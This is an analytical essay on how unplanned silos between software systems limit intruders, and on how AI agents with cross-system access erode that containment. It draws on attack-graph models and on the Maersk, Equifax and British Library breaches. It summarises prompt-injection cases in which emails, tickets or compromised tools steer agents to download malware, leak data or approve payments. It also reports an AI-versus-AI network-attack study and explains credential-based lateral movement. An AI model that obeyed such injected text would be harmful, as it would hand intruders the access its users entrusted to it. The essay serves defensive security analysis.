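# Accidental Security from Separate Software Systems, and How AI Agents Remove It

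## Containment that nobody planned

Most organisations run many software systems that do not work together. Okta, which sells login and access-control software, puts the average at more than 100 applications per enterprise. Organisations bought their payroll program and sales database, for example, in different decades from different suppliers, and each came with its own accounts and way of storing data. A silo is a system, or a group of systems, with data and accounts cut off from the rest of the organisation. Silos annoy the people who have to copy figures between them, but they also limit damage. An intruder in the sales database, or an employee who deletes the wrong records there, can do little harm to payroll. This limit is accidental containment when nobody set up the separation as a security measure.

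AI agents threaten this containment. An agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through other programs, and much of its usefulness comes from working across silos. Okta writes, "Silos contain breaches. Agents remove silos." Okta sells a remedy, so its claim needs testing, but people without that product to sell have raised similar concerns. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, objects that agents need access to a user's calendar, credit card, browser, contacts and messages all at once. Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* reports her saying that this breaks the "blood-brain barrier" between the operating system and the apps that run on it.

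### One company, one mailbox

A hypothetical company of 300 people makes heating controls. Its email runs on a cloud service. Customer records sit in a sales database that another firm hosts and that staff open in a browser. Payroll runs on an old program on one computer in the finance office. That computer has no network connection because whoever installed it saw no need for one. Once a month, the payroll clerk carries the payment file to another machine on a memory stick. The engineers keep the source code of the company's products on a server in their workshop. They built the workshop network before the rest of the office had one, and nobody has ever connected the two.

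Suppose an attacker tricks the sales manager into typing her password on a fake login page and takes over her mailbox. What can the attacker reach?

An intruder with the mailbox password can read years of contracts, price lists and attachments. They may also be able to get into the sales database. The mailbox password does not open it, but the "forgot password" link sends a reset message to the mailbox. *Web password recovery* (2018) describes how a third party who receives a reset message can use it to take control of the account. Personal details also help an intruder get into other accounts. *SMS Goes Nuclear* (2021), a study of logins that rely on text-message codes, maps how information from one compromised account serves as credentials for another, including cases where several accounts together supply everything that another requires.

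The intruder can't get into payroll or the source code, because the intruder has no route to either machine and the sales manager has no account on either. But the intruder can write to the payroll clerk in the manager's name and ask her to send the next salary to a new bank account. The FBI calls fraud of this general kind business email compromise. Reported losses came to almost $3.05 billion in 2025, according to CyberScoop (2026), most of it by wire transfer, and only investment fraud caused larger losses in the FBI's ranking. The silo therefore protects the payroll program and its records, but does little to protect the money if the clerk believes the email.

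Security people call an intruder's progress from the first compromised system to others lateral movement. In this example, the intruder moves from the mailbox to the sales database. MITRE's *Lateral Movement*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, adds that intruders may bring their own remote-access tools or use legitimate credentials, which can be stealthier. Reach, often called the blast radius, is the number or share of systems that someone can compromise from a given starting point. From the sales manager's mailbox, it is two of the four systems, counting the mailbox. Researchers have also measured reach in real networks.

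A designed boundary is a barrier that someone puts in place, enforces and maintains to limit access or damage. For example, the company might set up its sales database so that each manager sees only the customers in her own region. This boundary follows the rule of least privilege: a person or program gets only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder stated the rule in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), mainly as a way to limit damage from accidents or errors. The same reasoning covers break-ins. According to *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025), the harm from a hacked component stays within that component's privileges, although a component with few privileges can still trick others into acting for it. The payroll clerk's case is similar.

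Segmentation is the deliberate division of networks, accounts or data so that access to one part does not give access to another. The engineers' private network has the same effect, but nobody is responsible for it as a security measure. Someone could run a cable between the two networks to share a printer without breaking a rule or setting off an alarm.

### Enter the agent

The sales manager now uses an agent to prepare contract renewals. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that gives it tools to take a range of discretionary actions. Her agent has to read the customer's emails, look up the account, check whether the engineers have fixed the fault the customer complained about, and work out her commission.

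Each of those jobs needs a connector, a link that lets the agent read from or act in another system. For the sales database, the manager clicks "allow" and the database issues an access token, a digital key that lets one program use an account in another without the password. Payroll and the source code take more work, because someone in IT has to move payroll to a hosted service and join the engineers' network to the office network. The agent then has keys to all four systems, and anyone who can direct it can reach all four, within the limits of its permissions.

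The intruder may no longer need the manager's password. Prompt injection means putting text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction, and anyone can try this by emailing the manager. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives the example of a phishing email whose instructions lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) records a case in which a malicious ticket in Jira, a task-tracking program, caused the AI code editor Cursor to leak sensitive information.

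The six agencies' guidance also describes a scenario similar to that of the heating-controls company. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract repositories, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits all of the agent's access. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because the actions run under the agent's own identity. The agencies made up this scenario, so it isn't evidence of how often such attacks happen, but it shows that the new path runs through the agent. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that every mechanism shared between users is a potential path for information between them, and an agent with four connectors is a shared mechanism in this sense.

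A sensible company might let an agent cross silos because an agent that cannot is often not worth having. TechRadar's *Even AI agents aren't immune to silos* treats the silo as a defect. It gives the hypothetical example of a personnel agent that has to organise staff holidays but cannot open the calendars, and calls the money spent on such an agent wasted.

### What stops an intruder, and what only delays one

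"Separation" covers barriers of very unequal strength. One useful test is what Saltzer and Schroeder call the work factor, which compares the effort of getting round a protection with the attacker's resources. There are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. Someone who has to type each one at a terminal may well give up, while a computer that tries a million per second needs less than half a second. A barrier like this only slows attackers down, and its strength depends on the price of labour. Other barriers block attackers, and nobody can calculate a work factor for them because no amount of systematic trying defeats them. The attacker has to wait for a fault or find an error in how someone built them.

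The heating-controls company has six barriers, none of which it planned.

1. No network route. Payroll and the source code both have this protection against a person sitting in the sales manager's mailbox, and it blocks. The intruder has to get into the building, or get an infected memory stick into the clerk's hand. It comes close to what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete isolation, where neither information nor control can flow between compartments, but the monthly memory stick means that it falls short.
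2. Separate accounts. These block too, with the weakness that the reset message exposed: two accounts are only as separate as the ways of recovering them. An employee who uses one password everywhere has, for an intruder's purposes, one account.
3. Incompatible formats. The payroll program stores its records in a layout that nothing else in the company can open. This slows. Nobody encrypted the data, and a patient person with a copy of the file can work out which column is the salary.
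4. No programming interface, that is, no official way for other software to query the system. The payroll program has a screen and a keyboard. That stops a script which expects an interface, and it does not stop anyone who can sit down and copy what is on the screen, so it belongs with the barriers that slow. For ten thousand records the delay may be long enough that nobody bothers.
5. Ignorance of what exists elsewhere. An intruder who has never heard of the workshop server has to go looking for it, and MITRE notes that intruders often do have to explore a network to find their target. This slows. Saltzer and Schroeder were of two minds about it. They listed "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" among the outside aids that may supply part of the protection a system needs, yet one of their design principles is that a protection mechanism should not depend on the ignorance of attackers.
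6. The labour of combining. A salesman with legitimate access to the customer records and to some old shared mail folders could work out what most of his colleagues earn in commission. It would cost him a weekend of matching names and dates, and the weekend is the only thing in his way. This slows.

Okta describes an account manager's routine as 28 steps across five applications and treats this manual work only as a burden. An article about business agents on longform.social argues that the delay from such work also provides protection, because an analyst may hesitate before chaining a dozen sensitive queries, or decide seven steps into a task that something feels wrong. The article calls this an "accidental safety property" that no one designed but that existing controls depended on.

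Barriers that block access and barriers that only slow it also fail for different reasons. A missing route or a separate account blocks access until someone builds the route or issues a token, which the company itself authorizes when it installs a connector. Odd formats, missing interfaces, ignorance and tedium become weaker barriers when reading, searching and copying take less effort. An AI agent reduces that effort as much for an intruder who brings one as for the company.

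Barriers that only slow people down still prevent some damage, because a good deal of damage comes from slips and idle curiosity, and a small obstacle stops many of those. Whether such barriers count as security is open to dispute. Saltzer and Schroeder held roughly that features that only prevent mistakes may ensure that a breach is probably deliberate, but that it would be wrong to claim they make a system secure. That seems right for determined attackers, but it is too strict as a general judgment about damage.

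### Separation and diversity

The four systems at the heating-controls company are unconnected and run different software. People can easily credit one of these facts with protection that comes from the other.

The classic argument for using different software is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report for an American computer-industry association. It started from the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which by one estimate made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Computers that run the same software have the same flaws, so a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can attack them all in the same way. Two worms of the time, Nimda and Slammer, spread very quickly for this reason. If a disk fails in one of ten identical servers, the other nine carry on, but an attack that works on one works on all ten. *CyberInsecurity*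 therefore recommended diversifying, and proposed that no operating system should exceed half of the installed base in a critical industry or in a government.

Their claim about spare machines, though, is only that more computers with the same vulnerabilities cannot help "if an attack can reach them ...", which depends on how the computers are connected. Imagine that the company has two branch offices, each with a copy of the same payroll program on an unconnected computer. The two systems are identical and contain the same flaw, but because they are isolated, an intruder still has to get to each one separately.

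The mailbox and the sales database are the reverse case. They come from different suppliers and share no code, so a worm written for one might well fail on the other. The intruder still got from one to the other by using a password reset message. Passwords and access tokens work regardless of the underlying software, so software diversity is weak protection against anyone who uses them. Discussing the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's hosted email, El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that Microsoft's cloud services are so closely connected that an intruder may compromise a customer who uses only some of them.

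Critics of the 2003 report saw part of this early. "Today's interconnected systems are the real weak link," the analyst Michael Gartenberg said in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*. He added that monoculture had nothing to do with it and that Macintosh users had plenty of viruses when the Macintosh was popular. He went too far, because a worm needs both a route and a flaw, and if half the machines lack the flaw, that half survives. Microsoft itself later moved some way towards the report's position. In March 2006 it announced that it would scramble code in Windows Vista to make it more resilient to worms, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Scrambling adds diversity without separation, since the computers stay on the same network.

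Geer and his co-authors wanted different systems that work together through published interfaces, so that customers could change supplier. They never asked for the systems to be isolated. Connectors tend to run on such interfaces too. A company could follow the 2003 advice fully, buy every system from a different supplier, and then link them all to one agent.

### Three questions

Separation may have protected real companies less than the mailbox example suggests. The invented company in that example has convenient gaps between its networks, which seem to protect payroll records a fair amount and the sales database very little. Real networks may have had far fewer gaps, in which case agents have less protection to remove.

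The barriers that agents remove have to be considered one by one, because they fall for different reasons. A token can open a locked account, and a model can make tedious work easy, but the company controls only the token.

A company that tries to rebuild this containment on purpose has to decide how much of an agent's usefulness to give up. Okta says that an agent restricted to one system is "safe but useless". The six agencies accept much of that loss, and advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A middle position is that old rules such as least privilege may still work if they are adapted. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the replies to NIST's request, found widespread agreement that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity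 remain relevant but must be adapted to deal satisfactorily with agents.

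## How far an intruder can travel: the model and the measurements

Agents can remove only as much containment as real networks had. A list of who may open which system is a poor guide to that amount, because intruders combine permissions. The intruder in the sales manager's mailbox got into the sales database through a reset message, a route that no list of accounts would show. Researchers draw an attack graph to count these indirect routes across thousands of machines.

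### From one machine to the next

An attack graph consists of nodes and arrows, also called edges. In *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), the nodes are machines, user accounts and security groups, which are named sets of accounts that share the same rights. An arrow from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can also control the second. An intruder's reach is every node they can get to by following the arrows from their starting point.

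In their example, Alice has logged in to her desktop computer. She is an administrator of her laptop, and she belongs to a project group that has administrator rights on a test computer. One arrow runs from the desktop to Alice's account. Others run from her account to the laptop and the group, and from the group to the test computer. An intruder who takes over the desktop can therefore take over Alice's account, and through it the laptop, the group and the test computer. If someone removes Alice from the group, the intruder can no longer reach the test computer.

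The arrow runs from the desktop to Alice's account because anyone who controls the desktop can act as Alice. Under Kerberos, a widely used login service, Alice types her password once, and her computer stores a ticket that lets it act for her without asking for the password again. When she wants to change a file on Bob's computer, her computer uses the stored ticket to get a second one. The second ticket works only on Bob's machine, so Bob's computer can't use it to impersonate her elsewhere. But anyone who controls Alice's computer has the first ticket and can use it to request as many of the second kind as they like.

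Dunagan and his co-authors named the resulting attack an identity snowball. It goes like this:

1. The intruder takes over Alice's desktop. If she is not logged in, the intruder waits until she is.
2. The intruder looks for other machines where Alice has administrator rights, perhaps by searching her email for machine names or watching which computers hers connects to. Her ticket then lets the intruder install software on them.
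3. On each new machine, the intruder collects the tickets of other people who log in there, and repeats the process with their rights.

None of this exploits a flaw in Kerberos, and a firewall may not help. *Breaking Ambient Trust* (Bajaber, Ji and Gao, 2026) describes a firewall that lets an administrator's computer connect to a sensitive server, but not a colleague's. The colleague emails the administrator a malicious program and uses it to connect to the server from her computer. The firewall's rules cover only network addresses and ports, so they don't distinguish his program from her own software. The paper calls this ambient trust, meaning that every program on a computer inherits that computer's access.

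SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) contrasts attack graphs with the access lists that auditors check. SpecterOps sells software for finding attack paths and also tests companies' defences. It has found networks where every ordinary user was an administrator on every workstation, sometimes for years. Nobody noticed, because the users never exercised the right. This ignorance protected the workstations only until an intruder took over one of those accounts.

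### Three computers, worked by hand

*Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (Chen, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) models this process mathematically. Its simplest model includes only which users can access which hosts (computers on the network), leaving out groups and login times.

Suppose the heating-controls company has connected the engineers' network to the office network. The sales manager uses an office PC and a shared file server. An engineer uses the file server and the workshop server that holds the source code. The access matrix A has one row for each user and one column for each host, with a 1 where the user can enter the host and a 0 otherwise.

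| A | Office PC | File server | Workshop server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales manager | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Engineer | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Aᵀ is the table A with its rows and columns swapped. Their product, B = AᵀA, has a row and a column for each host. Each entry of B counts the users who can enter both the row's host and the column's host.

| B | Office PC | File server | Workshop server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office PC | 1 | 1 | 0 |
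| File server | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Workshop server | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The 2 in the middle means that two people can enter the file server. The zeros in the corners mean that nobody can enter both the office PC and the workshop server.

The state of the attack after t steps is r(t), a list with one number per host: 1 if the intruder has compromised it and 0 if not. Compromise then spreads by the rule

r(t+1) = T(r(t) + B r(t)).

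T replaces any number above 1 with 1 and leaves other numbers unchanged, because a host counts as compromised whether the intruder has one way in or three. In words, every compromised host stays compromised, and every host that shares a user with one of them becomes compromised too.

The intruder starts on the office PC, so r(0) = (1, 0, 0). In the first step, multiplying by B gives (1, 1, 0), adding r(0) gives (2, 1, 0), and the cap reduces this to r(1) = (1, 1, 0). The intruder has used the sales manager's rights to enter the file server. In the second step, B r(1) is (2, 3, 1), adding r(1) gives (3, 4, 1), and the cap reduces this to r(2) = (1, 1, 1). The engineer also uses the file server, so the intruder has used the engineer's rights to enter the workshop server. A third step changes nothing. The intruder has reached all three hosts, although no employee can enter all three.

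Suppose the company now gives the engineer a second account just for the file server, and bars the old account from it. The engineer can still do everything, with some extra logging in. But the file server and the workshop server no longer share an account, so the same calculation stops at (1, 1, 0). Chen and his co-authors call this segmentation, and they tried it on a real company's records.

### What one shared account can do

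A simpler calculation shows what happens when something joins silos together. Suppose that N systems fall into silos of sizes s₁, s₂ and so on. From any system in a silo an intruder can reach all the others in it, and nothing outside. An intruder who starts at a random system lands in a silo of size sᵢ with probability sᵢ/N, and then reaches sᵢ systems. The average reach is therefore

(s₁² + s₂² + …) / N.

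Here is the result for 100 systems:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Average reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ten silos of ten | 10 × 10² / 100 | 10 |
| One account joins four of the silos | (40² + 6 × 10²) / 100 | 22 |
| One account joins all ten | 100² / 100 | 100 |

A silo's size counts twice in the average number of systems an intruder can reach, because an intruder is more likely to start in a large silo and can reach more systems from there. Joining two silos of sizes a and b adds 2ab/N to the average. With N = 100 systems, joining two silos of ten adds 2, and joining two silos of fifty adds 50. The average doesn't show how unevenly the added exposure is spread. When one account joins four silos of ten, an intruder in any of those 40 systems can reach all 40, while an intruder in any of the other 60 can still reach only ten.

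In *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*, Tyagi and Murugesan (2025) estimate blast radius as the average share of a network that an intruder compromises, taken over every possible starting point. For silos like these, where every step succeeds, this estimate equals the formula above divided by N, so 22 systems out of 100 becomes 22 percent. Tyagi and Murugesan work for ColorTokens, which sells segmentation software.

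These are worst-case numbers, because they assume that an intruder can pick up the joining account from any system in the silos and that the account gives control of every system in them. They also assume that the intruder never fails, gives up or gets caught. Chen's model similarly lets the intruder use the rights of everyone who can enter a compromised host, whether or not they have logged in there recently. Every system counts equally, whether it is a printer or the customer database. The count includes only systems the intruder fully controls, so an intruder whose account can only read files in another silo could leak everything in it without adding to the count.

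Counting direct connections is the wrong way to judge separation, because a few new links can greatly extend an intruder's reach while barely changing the count. *How segmented is my network?* (Dube, 2026) proposes measuring segmentation as the share of machine pairs that policy bars from contacting each other directly. Testing 97 random pairs is enough to estimate this share to within ten percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, however large the network is. In ten separate silos of ten machines each, 450 of the 4,950 possible pairs can communicate, so policy bars 90.9 percent. Adding nine links that join the silos in a chain lowers the score only to 90.7 percent but raises the worst-case average reach from 10 machines to 100.

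Dube leaves out movement through intermediate machines on purpose, to get a single number that is easy to interpret. As a result, low figures for direct contact are a poor guide to how far an intruder could travel. He tested his method on traffic that Cisco sensors had recorded in companies' networks over several days. In most of these networks, fewer than 5 percent of the pairs of machines had communicated, and in the densest, with 1,447 machines, 10.2 percent had. Policy probably permits more contact than this, since a backup route may sit unused for weeks.

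### A large organisation in March 2007

Dunagan and his co-authors, who worked at Microsoft, had much better data on reach. They obtained eight and a half days of login records from one large organisation, along with its lists of groups and administrator rights. The resulting graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts, 62,725 security groups and about 4.5 million arrows. They then randomly sampled 1,000 machines that someone had logged in to during that period and calculated how far an intruder could get from each.

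The intruder could start from any one of 981 of the 1,000 machines and compromise more than 1,000 others. The researchers did not publish larger figures, for confidentiality, so the true reach may have been far greater.

Such an organisation could easily have looked well divided on paper. Two departments might each buy their own servers, employ their own administrators and think of their systems as separate. But if both use single sign-on, where one login opens many systems, then a person or group with rights in both departments links them. The snowball grows by using the same tickets that make single sign-on convenient. By 2009 single sign-on had begun to spread beyond individual organisations, and cloud applications could recognise people by their AOL or Yahoo! accounts. Single sign-on therefore removed some accidental containment earlier, without any AI.

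The links often came from routine administration. An administrator moved to another team and kept the old rights. Someone gave a large group access to a computer because the presenter for a talk had not yet been chosen, then forgot to revoke the access. A maintenance script logged in to every machine with the same powerful account, so an intruder on any one of them could take over the rest. Each decision made sense locally, but nobody planned the paths that the decisions created together, and the researchers argued that large organisations had no tools to see them.

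Many of the paths also served no purpose. Heat-ray, the researchers' software, proposed 900 arrows or groups of arrows to remove in each round. To ensure that people could still do their jobs, the researchers accepted only proposals that fitted guidelines they had drawn up after working with the organisation's administrators. In the first round they accepted nine removals of administrator rights from large groups and 69 changes to automated scripts, which cut the number of dangerous starting points from 981 to 453. After ten rounds they had accepted 1,745 of 9,000 proposals, and 41 dangerous starting points remained. The exercise took less than three hours, not counting the work of making the changes. These improvements are calculated, and no one tested them by attacking the network.

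Less careful cuts worked less well because there were so many redundant paths. When the researchers only restricted where powerful accounts could log in, an intruder could still reach over 1,000 machines from more than 776 of 1,000 starting points.

This result complicates the claim that agents remove accidental containment, because in this organisation there was hardly any left to remove among the machines that shared a login service. But the researchers studied only one organisation, since data like this could also show attackers how to move through a network, and their graph covered only machines in its central records. A payroll computer with no network connection and its own password would have gained nothing from single sign-on, and an intruder could not have reached it by a snowball attack. If agents do threaten accidental containment, they threaten it mainly in the systems that single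 sign-on never joined.

### Other networks

Chen and his co-authors used logs from another large enterprise, with 5,863 users and 4,474 hosts. The logs contained 8,413 user-host pairings, or fewer than 1.5 hosts per user on average. The researchers picked five hosts at random as the intruder's starting points and ran their model. A fuller version of the model also counts application traffic between hosts and uses invented odds of compromise. In that version, the intruder could reach more than half of the hosts.

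They then split accesses off into new accounts, as in the engineer's case. On the graph of users and hosts alone, splitting 15 percent of the accesses cut reach to nearly a third of its original level. Starting with the busiest hosts worked best but also created the most new accounts. The researchers concede that people may be reluctant to juggle several accounts in their daily work, which single sign-on had spared them from doing.

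More recent figures concern Active Directory, Microsoft's service for managing accounts and permissions in Windows networks. Administrators use the term Tier Zero for the accounts and systems that control everything else. According to a data sheet from SpecterOps (2025), an average of more than 70 percent of users have at least one attack path to Tier Zero. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) gives about the same figure, but takes it from Jared Atkinson, SpecterOps's chief technology officer. Both figures almost certainly come from one measurement by SpecterOps, which sells a remedy for the problem.

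It does fit Ngo's broader account, though. He writes that attack-graph analysis is now standard practice in the industry, but paths to Tier Zero still appear because administrators make configuration errors and log in where they shouldn't. New paths would therefore appear after a one-time cleanup like the one the Heat-ray researchers did on paper.

Not all networks let an intruder move freely. *D2M* (Freitas, Wicker and colleagues, 2020) simulated intruders using 30 days of login records from each of three networks, two at Microsoft and one at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Each intruder started on an ordinary machine and tried to reach the domain controller, the server that decides who can access what.

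| Network | Machines | Simulated attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, smaller | 100 | 52.5% |
| Microsoft, larger | 2,039 | 0.5% |
| Los Alamos | 14,813 | 97.6% |

The percentages are rough because the researchers did not know which passwords and tickets each machine held and had to guess which machine was the domain controller. They assigned the passwords and tickets at random, under loose, medium and strict policies. But guesswork alone is unlikely to explain a range from 0.5 to 97.6 percent. The larger Microsoft network had fewer than two links per machine, while Los Alamos had about fifteen. An agent with accounts throughout the larger Microsoft network could remove a great deal of separation, but it could remove much less at Los Alamos.

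### Possible paths and likely ones

An arrow in an attack graph means that an intruder could take a step, not that the intruder will find it, manage it or get away with it. Tyagi and Murugesan therefore give each step after the first a probability. In one of their examples, an intruder on a web server can reach an application server, and from there a database. A plain attack graph counts the database as reachable, but Tyagi and Murugesan give the second step a 30 percent chance. This and the other weights lower the average blast radius from 78 percent of the three machines to 70 percent. The weights are judgments about types of connection, not measured rates. In another example, a remote-desktop session gets 90 percent because it lets an intruder keep working from the new machine, while a database connection gets 20 percent.

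The same correction matters for joined silos. If an intruder who starts in one of the four joined silos can exploit the joining account only three times in ten, average reach is 13.6 systems instead of 22. If better tools raise that rate to nine in ten, average reach rises to 20.8 without any change in permissions. Connectors add arrows to the graph, and an intruder's use of AI makes the existing arrows easier to follow.

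Time gave defenders little protection in the organisation that Dunagan and his co-authors studied. They repeated their calculation assuming that every ticket disappears immediately after login, so an intruder has to catch people as they log in. Starting from the median of 100 random machines, the intruder could still take over more than 700 others within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

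Effort is another measure, and it can differ greatly between policies that allow the same reach. In the Los Alamos simulations, stricter control of administrator credentials made almost no difference to whether the intruder eventually won. But the average path to the domain controller, for an intruder with no prior knowledge of the network, grew from 45 machines under the loosest policy to 249 under the strictest. Breaking into 249 machines takes longer and gives the defenders many more chances to notice.

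Results from human testers suggest that many of the possible paths are nonetheless usable. Ngo cites a 2020 survey in which penetration testers, people companies hire to break in, gained full control of up to 82 percent of the networks they assessed.

*Synthetic APTs* (2026) tested AI attackers against AI defenders on two networks, in runs of about five and a half hours. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since surpassed. In ten runs with a different model defending, the attacker took over between six and twelve machines in each of five attempts on an ordinary enterprise network, while all five attempts on a segmented, military-style network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. With Opus 4.6 on both sides, the segmented network again lost no target machines in five runs, although one attacker mapped about 40 of its hosts. The two networks may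 differ in more than their segmentation, and a stronger model might find a way through, but the segmentation held even in runs where the attackers made more than 80,000 password guesses.

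## What past breaches show about separated systems

Reviews of real breaches record where intruders went and, less often, what they failed to reach. Detailed accounts exist of the large breaches at the shipping company Maersk and the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, and at the British Library in 2023. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover has published much less about the 2025 attack that stopped its factories. Separation seems to have limited the damage in a few places, but an old, fragmented collection of systems can also give an intruder more access than an orderly one.

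### Maersk: seven minutes

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya brought down most of the Windows computers at Maersk, a Danish company that handled one in seven of the world's shipping containers, according to Fortune (2017). It arrived through an automatic update to MeDoc, a program for filing tax returns in Ukraine. In Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*, Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's security chief the following year, traced the first infection to a user in the Odessa office.

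NotPetya could spread in several ways. One relied on a Windows flaw that Maersk had already patched, so it failed. Another stole login credentials from one computer and used them on others. Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief at the time, explained in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* why this worked so well. The server that ran MeDoc was due to move to the cloud, and the day before the attack, an administrator with rights across the Windows network logged in to it, made an inventory and logged out. NotPetya stole that administrator's credential first.

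Banks said that the malware infected 55,000 user devices and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, when it "basically ran out of things to infect". He also gave the total number of servers as 6,200, which conflicts with the first count, but the scale is not in doubt. Of 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office, only eight still worked, he said in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. He ordered a shutdown of the whole network, but it took six to eight hours, too long to save most of the machines. The attack was an identity snowball like the one Dunagan and his co-authors described, started by a single stolen login.

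The malware also destroyed the directory of accounts and permissions, which Maersk needed to restart its Windows network. According to The Cipher Brief, the company kept copies of this directory on 150 domain controllers but had no backups. One controller survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. It was probably in Lagos, Nigeria. Banks, who ran the recovery, and Powell both place it there, although The Cipher Brief places it in Ghana. A local administrator took out the hard drive, and Maersk's corporate jet collected the administrator and the drive. Rebuilding the directory still took nine days, but Banks thinks the drive saved as much as four weeks.

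The Lagos controller had no special protection. It was on the same network as the others, and NotPetya would presumably have destroyed it too if the power had come back a day earlier. Maersk was able to recover because of a coincidental power cut, which is even less dependable as protection than an unplanned silo.

Software diversity also helped. NotPetya attacked Windows, while Maersk's mainframes, Linux machines and storage network escaped infection. The company could therefore recover data from backups, although the index to those backups was on an infected server.

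The first reports said every Maersk unit was affected, but a day later Maersk's *Cyber attack update* (2017) listed seven businesses that were still operating normally, including its oil, drilling and tanker companies. The chief executive later said that the attack had mainly hit the container line, the port terminals and the logistics company Damco, according to IBTimes UK's *'NotPetya' cyberattack cost world's largest shipping operator Maersk $300m*. Maersk's update did not explain why the seven businesses could keep operating. They may have had separate networks, or they may have been able to work for a while without their computers.

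Estimates of the loss vary with what people count. The early figure was $300 million. In 2019, Banks cited $350 million in lost revenue, and in 2025 cited $700 million for the attack and recovery, excluding lost revenue.

A deliberate limit on administrator rights might have saved most of Maersk's machines. Banks said that staff at a previous employer had no permanent administrator rights and had to request them for a limited period. He guessed that with that rule, NotPetya would have hit 400 to 500 machines at Maersk. Gavin Ashton, who worked on identity systems at Maersk, wrote in remarks that Sekurak quotes that segmentation would have helped to slow the spread, but that the fundamental failure was in managing powerful accounts.

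### Equifax: 48 unrelated databases

Equifax collects credit histories and sells them to lenders. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reconstructed the Equifax breach in *DATA PROTECTION* (2018).

In March 2017, a government team published a warning about a flaw in Apache Struts, free software for building web applications. Two days later, intruders scanning Equifax's systems found the flaw on the website where people dispute errors in their credit reports. They confirmed that they could run commands there but took nothing. On 13 May, in what Equifax officials described as a separate incident, attackers got in through the same website and began taking data.

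Equifax had passed the warning on to its administrators, but its mailing list was out of date, so the people who should have installed the patch never received it. A network scan a week later also missed the flaw.

The dispute website used three databases. From there, the attackers searched other systems and found a store of personal data that also held unencrypted usernames and passwords. They used these to open 48 more databases unrelated to the website. Equifax had therefore separated the databases by account, but it had not protected the passwords or segmented the databases from one another. Either measure might have kept the attackers to a small part of the data.

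The attackers sent about 9,000 queries, many more than normal work required, but Equifax didn't limit how often anyone could query a database. A device that inspected network traffic should have caught them, but it couldn't inspect encrypted traffic because its digital certificate had expired. GAO dates the expiry to about ten months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee found that Equifax had gone 19 months without renewing the certificate. On 29 July, after an administrator replaced it, inspection resumed and signs of the intrusion appeared. The attack had lasted about 76 days.

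The Equifax attackers obtained personal information on at least 145.5 million people, including names, birth dates and Social Security numbers, as well as about 209,000 credit card numbers. They apparently did not get into the company's core credit-reporting databases, which Equifax later used to identify people from partial stolen records. GAO did not explain why in its account of the attack, so the account is not evidence that either a planned or an accidental barrier protected those databases.

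GAO relied on Equifax's officials and documents, including a consultant's forensic report, and did not check the company's security controls itself. Equifax is unlikely to have invented such an unflattering account, but it may have left things out.

### The British Library: old systems and new ones

Of the four breaches, the attack on the British Library allows the best comparison, because the same intruders encountered both old systems on the library's own network and newer ones hosted by other firms. The library published its findings in *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024).

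The intruders probably entered through a server that let outside contractors and the library's administrators log in remotely with only a password. In 2020, the library had introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, for cloud applications such as email, but not for its on-site network because of cost, practicality and disruption to other work. The library thinks the attackers probably obtained a privileged account's password by phishing or repeated guessing, but they destroyed too much evidence for anyone to be sure. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, was more definite. Its *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025) attributed the escalation to an administrator account without multi-factor authentication.

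The first sign of an intruder dates from 23:29 on 25 October 2023. Three minutes later, the intruder first moved to other parts of the network. Within the hour, monitoring software blocked the suspicious activity. The security manager extended the block and ran a scan, which found nothing. Later that day, after studying the logs, colleagues reset the password and unblocked the account. In the early hours of 28 October, 440 gigabytes of data left the network. The library discovered the attack that morning, when a member of the technology team could not log in.

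A criminal group called Rhysida copied about 600 gigabytes of data from the British Library, nearly half a million documents. It also encrypted data, destroyed servers and demanded a ransom, which the library did not pay. Readers had no searchable online catalogue until 15 January 2024. Computer Weekly's *British Library opens up over ransomware attack to help others* put the possible cost of recovery at up to £7 million.

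The library's email, finance, personnel and payroll systems ran in the cloud and came through largely unharmed. Either their separation from the library's other systems or their multi-factor authentication, which the library had installed as a defence, might have kept out an intruder with a stolen password.

Separate hosting also protected the systems better than it protected the information. The attackers copied whole sections of the network drives that the finance, technology and personnel teams used, and these files made up about 60 percent of what they took. Payroll could run normally while documents from the same departments went up for sale.

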